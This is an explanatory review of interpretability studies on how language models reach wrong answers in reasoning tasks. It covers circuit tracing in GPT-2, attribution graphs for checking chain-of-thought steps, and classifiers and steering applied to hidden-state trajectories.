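Adding 63 heads to the circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1% of 225. Its agreement with the model on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Comparable random additions reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Adding a constant to the wrong name's score reproduced 20.4%, with the same drop in agreement on right answers. The selected heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong, beyond a general preference for the repeated name.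 But there were more added heads than heads in the original circuit, so no single component accounts for the errors.

The researchers then traced how the additions changed 137 answers. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital, and the last words are "Courtney gave a bone to". The next word should be "Sara", but GPT-2 favours "Courtney". The restored heads pass on information about the object, "bone", which changes the output of the inhibition heads. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. Inserting only this changed inhibition signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors.

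Replacing the object's contribution with that of "snack" restored the correct name in 107 cases. Holding the inhibition heads' output fixed removed 68 of those corrections. Five first-layer heads had a smaller effect by changing how later heads find the correct name.

The same heads copy the right name or the wrong one, depending on the output of earlier heads, so these errors don't come from a separate circuit for wrong names. This matches the overlap between writing heads that Li and colleagues found in the coin-flip problems. "Competition" is therefore a reasonable description of the two names' scores, but it fits less well if it means two independent lines of reasoning.

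### Graphs of single reasoning steps

All of these tasks require one answer without written steps. At Meta, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, studied the steps of written solutions by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used an attribution graph, which maps how much each part of the model contributes to an output on one particular input. They built it as follows:

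1. Replace each multilayer perceptron with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate it using 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as multiplication.
2. Start from the most probable next tokens at the end of a step and trace their support back through the active features to the words of the text.
3. Keep the nodes and connections that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.

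The researchers summarised each graph as a set of numbers, including how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from these numbers. They discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution, since it is unclear whether a correct calculation from a wrong number counts as an error.

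The scores here give the chance that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random right one, so 50% is chance:

| | True/false expressions | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Graph classifier | 75.9% | 92.5% | 70.2% |
| Best alternative method | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| Entropy | 53.6% | 60.0% | 56.7% |
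| Graph from just before the step | 68.7% | 86.0% | 70.3% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors that the final probabilities do not. Entropy gave a poor result when Zhao and colleagues measured it at the end of the step, after the mistake was already in the text. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who measured it at the token where the error occurred.

A graph from the end of a step may reflect the consequences of an error rather than its cause, so the last row is the most relevant to competition. On arithmetic and school mathematics, most or all of the signal was present before the model wrote the step. But the classifier may partly be detecting how hard the problem is.

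Even on arithmetic, the classifier is far from a reliable error detector. When set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, it also flags 37% of the right ones. Because errors are rare, only about 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

The patterns mostly fail to transfer between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on school mathematics, and one trained on school mathematics scored 55.1% on arithmetic, both below the best alternative method. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance. The poor transfer counts against a single internal signature of failed reasoning, though differences in wording and format between the tasks could also hinder transfer.

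When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graph measurements in two dimensions, wrong steps clustered inside the wider spread of right ones, so they call many errors "near misses". The term refers to the similarity of the graphs, not to how close the correct token's score was to the wrong one's.

### Correcting a step through one feature

Zhao and colleagues used the graphs to correct two errors. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early. The graph showed a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147.

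The other expression was −(5 + 4 × 9). The model worked out 41 correctly but then subtracted it from −1, giving −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature led it to multiply 41 by −1 instead.

Both repairs fit the idea that two operations were competing for the next step. But suppressing "multiply" in the first expression leaves addition as the only operation available, so the model may not have been close to choosing it. The paper doesn't report margins, how the effect compares with that of random features, or how often such repairs fail.

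Graphs of this kind also can't show why a head attended to a particular word. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* that the standard procedure keeps each head's attention pattern fixed while tracing contributions, so the graph can show only what the head copied. This is a limitation for the names task, where most of the traced errors arose from where heads attended. Guo and colleagues raised Llama-3 8B's accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6% on questions about a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages by reweighting attention towards the question, but they tested the full set of changes and not individual heads.

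### Tracing the wrong token's lead

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing competition directly, because it traces the logit margin between the wrong token and a correct alternative. The study started with 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks. A failure qualified only if the researchers could identify the first wrong token, replacing that token produced a correct solution, and the wrong token's logit was more than 1 higher than the alternative's. Between 17% and 41% of the failures qualified, depending on the benchmark. Because the margin requirement excludes cases where the two tokens were nearly tied, these percentages don't measure how common such cases are.

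In one case, the model had to repeat a request and then give an answer that started with `<<`. It repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First", the next word of the instructions. The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for `<<`. Contributions to the two tokens grew at similar rates through the early layers. At layer 16, contributions to `<<` roughly doubled and overtook those to "First", but later layers added more to "First" than to `<<`.

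This resembles a contest that is close in the middle of the network and has a clear winner at the end. But the figures come from tracing the final lead backwards and dividing it up, so they don't show which token the model would have favoured if it had stopped at layer 16.

In most of the qualifying failures on three of the benchmarks, the contributions of individual input words were enough to suggest an explanation, usually that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. Errors in mathematics were harder to explain. After writing that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4, one model chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1, and Tan and colleagues could not find the reason in either the input words or the graph. They suggest that explaining such errors may require tracing individual neurons.

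## Paths through the model's hidden states

Tracing an error to individual neurons takes a separate analysis for each mistake. Researchers can avoid this work by recording the model's internal vector at a few points in each written solution and comparing the hidden-state paths that end in a right answer with those that end in a wrong one.

### Where right and wrong solutions separate

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced these paths in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, using three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model solved school mathematics problems with greedy decoding, producing one solution per problem and starting each step with a marker such as "Step 1:". The researchers saved the hidden-state vector at the token just before each step marker and just before the marker introducing the answer.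 A four-step solution therefore becomes five points in a 4,096-dimensional space.

The vectors contain information about how far the solution has progressed. A linear classifier can distinguish the vector before step 1 from all the others with over 99% accuracy at every layer, and later steps become easier to tell apart in deeper layers. Classifiers trained on one version of the model mostly work on the others. They still reached 83% to 93% accuracy at their best layers when the model used its own layout.

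To compare right and wrong solutions, Sun and colleagues measured how far the final-layer vector moves between points. These are the averages for the instruction-tuned model:

| Part of the path | Right solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

The researchers conclude that right and wrong solutions follow much the same path early on and diverge late. The table is weak evidence that the early paths coincide, because it gives only the distance moved between steps. Two paths could each move 170 units between the first two steps and end up far apart. The angles they measured between consecutive vectors have the same limitation.

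They also trained a classifier to predict from the vectors whether the final answer would be correct. Its ROC-AUC score is the chance that it rates a random correct solution above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With vectors from the first two or three steps, it averaged at most 0.63 across layers. With vectors from the end of the path, it averaged 0.83 and reached 0.87 at the best layer, or 0.85 over three training runs. The number of steps alone gave 0.65, and logit-lens measures such as entropy gave at most 0.77. The vectors therefore contain information about failures that these simpler measures don't capture.

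The late measurements include the vector just before the answer marker, when the model has already written all its steps. The classifier may therefore be detecting the consequences of an error already in the text, although Sun and colleagues call the method mid-reasoning prediction. A classifier using only that last vector scored 0.86 over three runs, so adding the path leading to it made no measurable difference. The classifier also transfers poorly. Its score fell to 0.73 on competition mathematics, 0.64 on general exam questions, and 0.60 on school problems when the model chose its own layout.

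### Steering towards the average correct path

A classifier of this kind can limit interventions to solutions that seem about to fail. Inserting "Wait, let me double check." before every answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 points, but inserting it only when the classifier predicted a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The most successful insertion, which started another step, raised accuracy by 0.9 points. It corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that the classifier had flagged, but made 14 correct solutions wrong.

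Another method changes the vectors directly. Sun and colleagues averaged the vectors of correct training solutions at each step to get an ideal path. As the model solves a new problem, the software compares the model's vector with the ideal one at every step and moves it closer if the two are too far apart. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, but barely changed on shorter ones. These percentages could come from as few as 171 six-step and 65 seven-step problems, so the gains may be only 13 and 5 more correct answers.

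The ideal path is an average over many problems with different answers, so it can't contain the answer to any one of them. Steering towards it may help the model calculate more reliably, but it doesn't strengthen a particular correct candidate the way copying in a vector for "Matthew" would.

### Hard questions and bad paths

Because there was only one attempt at each problem, the right and wrong paths came from different problems. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) objects that a classifier can then do well by recognising hard problems. Suppose a model gets one problem right in 90% of its attempts and another in 10%. A classifier that gives every attempt at the first problem the same high score, and every attempt at the second the same low score, has an ROC-AUC of 0.90. It uses no information about the paths, and its ROC-AUC on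 attempts at the same problem would be 0.5.

He and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each question from four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained classifiers on the vectors 15% of the way through and tested them in both ways:

| Benchmark | Across questions | Within the same question |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

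They also cut solutions short, added "The answer is" and sampled 128 completions. When the cut came near the beginning, almost none of the completions were correct, but a classifier could already predict fairly well whether the full solution would succeed. The model couldn't yet give the answer, so the classifier's predictions were probably based on the question. In a preregistered test, Bulut similarly found that summary measures of a run's internal dynamics did not detectably improve a prediction based on the problem's difficulty.

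These results mainly undermine early prediction, which was already weak in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Another of He and colleagues' classifiers is a closer check on the late signal, because they trained it on the vectors just before the answer in one greedy solution per question. With Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked solutions to the same question with a score of 0.71 on school mathematics, 0.83 on competition mathematics and 0.65 on logical deduction. So part of the late signal concerns the solution, not just the question.

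### Matching solutions phase by phase

He and colleagues' own method, PAIR, compares only solutions to the same question at the same stage:

1. Divide every path into K phases, where K is the most common number of steps. Step j of a solution with L steps goes into phase 1 + round[(j − 1)(K − 1) / (L − 1)].
2. Within each phase, pair the vectors of right solutions with those of wrong solutions to the same question.
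3. For each phase, find a direction along which the right solution's vector tends to score higher than the wrong one's.

With five phases, step 2 of a three-step solution and step 5 of a nine-step solution both fall into phase 3. Matching by step number would instead compare step 2 of each, which might be the main calculation in one and only set-up in the other.

The directions separated right from wrong solutions better in later phases. In the last phase, their scores within the same question ranged from 0.61 to 0.94 across models and benchmarks, and from 0.74 to 0.77 for Llama 3.1 8B.

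Even within one question, a classifier can detect something other than reasoning quality. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared 237 pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same question. In 185 pairs, the wrong attempt stated its final answer earlier. The classifier rated the right attempt higher in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others, so its success depended largely on timing. PAIR's phases reduce differences in timing but may not remove them.

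He and colleagues then steered Llama 3.1 8B by pushing its vectors along these directions whenever their score fell below the usual range for correct solutions:

| Benchmark | Unmodified | Steered | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% | 84.6% | 38.7% | 3.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 42.0% | 47.3% | 12.6% | 4.7% |
| Logical deduction | 74.6% | 76.0% | 57.8% | 17.9% |

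The percentages fit test sets of 150, 150 and 75 questions, which would make the net gains eight, eight and one. On logical deduction, 11 wrong answers would have become right and 10 right answers would have become wrong, about what one might expect from a general disturbance. A comparison with random directions of the same strength would show how much of the effect depends on the direction.

Steering worked best early in the solution, although the vectors were easiest to classify late. Steering only the first phase raised accuracy on school mathematics to 83.3%, while steering only the fourth or the fifth left it unchanged. On the other two benchmarks, the full method did no better than steering the first phase alone. According to He and colleagues, an early change affects more of the remaining reasoning, whereas late vectors are closer to the outcome and so easier to classify.

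### Late separation and early errors

Zhu and colleagues found that most failures in long solutions began in the first 30% of the text. This is compatible with late separation, because a failure begins with one invalid segment of text, while the separation is a difference between averages over many solutions. If a model writes 42 instead of 41 in an early step, its vectors may stay close to those of a correct solution until it has built several more steps on the wrong number. Averaging also hides early errors, since only some of the wrong solutions have gone wrong by any given step. Zhu and colleagues also studied much longer solutions than Sun and colleagues, whose solutions had a median of four steps.

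*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) calls the beginning of a solution recoverable if the model can still reach a correct answer from it. A solution may remain recoverable well after its first error if the model has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. Lining up the paths at the first error, and then at the point where the solution stops being recoverable, would show whether the vectors separate at either point.

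### Wrong plans in small models

In an older study, *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) did find internal mistakes before they appeared in the text. They trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on artificial word problems. Each problem lists, in random order, how quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom depend on one another. The arithmetic is easy because every number is between 0 and 22. The training solutions compute only the quantities needed for the answer, each one after those it depends on.

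The researchers stopped the text at a chosen point, added the name of a quantity, and trained nearly linear classifiers on the resulting vectors. Before the solution began, one classifier predicted whether the quantity was necessary for the answer. At the start of the solution and after every sentence, another predicted whether the quantity was ready to compute, meaning that the model already had everything the quantity depends on.

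The readiness classifier was right about 99% of the time overall. For the first quantity that a model wrongly tried to compute, the classifier was right only 57% to 77% of the time, depending on the test. In the other cases, the vector already marked the quantity as ready when it wasn't. Models also sometimes computed unneeded quantities in otherwise correct solutions. In 51% to 83% of those cases, the vectors had marked the quantity as necessary before the first written step.

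Ye and colleagues conclude that many mistakes are systematic rather than accidents of generation. When the vector marks the wrong quantity as ready, the error looks more like a confident mistake than the result of competition. But in most of the first wrong steps, the classifier correctly predicted that the quantity was not ready, and the model computed it anyway. The model had the right information, but nothing shows that this information supported a different next step.

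### Support, commitment and checking

In October 2026, Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, introduced CauTrace, which scores each token's hidden state for seven functions. Five of them support an answer, for example by recalling facts or calculating. The other two are commitment to an answer and checking it. CauTrace finds the average position of a function in the text, weighted by its score:

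average position = Σ t × score(t) / Σ score(t)

Ding and colleagues used nine sets of factual and reasoning questions to compare right and wrong answers by four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters:

| Measure | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment after support, in tokens | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Checking after commitment, in tokens | −0.3 | 16.3 |
| Strength of checking divided by strength of commitment | 4.2 | 1.1 |

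In wrong answers, commitment came almost as early as support, and checking came later and was relatively weaker. The delay in checking was not significant in two of the four models.

The labels used to train the classifiers are a serious weakness. Ding and colleagues generated them automatically from the type of task, the position in the text and whether the evaluator marked the answer correct. Some of the difference in scores between right and wrong answers may therefore come from the labels themselves. The comparison also mixes tasks. The models got 72% of commonsense questions right and failed on 72% of formal mathematics problems, so He and colleagues' objection applies here too.

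Weak checking is not a general sign of failure either. In *PRISM*, Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) used another model to label the steps written by four reasoning models. Wrong solutions moved from calculation to checking more often than right ones, and returned from checking to calculation 5.9 percentage points less often. The four models reasoned at length, whereas Ding and colleagues asked for two to four short steps.

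About half of the failures in Chang and colleagues' study ran to at least 100 steps, and these typically stated a candidate answer eight times. That could mean several answers were competing in the text, but the counts don't show whether the answers differed or whether any was correct.

### One path per run

None of this shows that two candidates were active in the same run. Suppose a model writes "Matthew" in half of its runs and "Alexander" in the other half, and computes only the name it writes each time. The two groups of paths would separate clearly without any competition, though they could separate just as clearly if both names were active in every run and one narrowly won.

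Successful steering also doesn't show that the correct answer was already present when the researchers made the change, especially if they made it in the first phase, before the model had done most of the calculation.

When two attempts answer the same question, the separation of their paths cannot explain why their texts first differ. A model's vectors depend only on the text so far, so the two attempts have identical vectors, apart from rounding, until they differ in a token. Any competition over that token therefore takes place while the vectors are still the same. An experimenter could look for it with the logit lens and knockouts at the last token before a right and a wrong attempt diverge.
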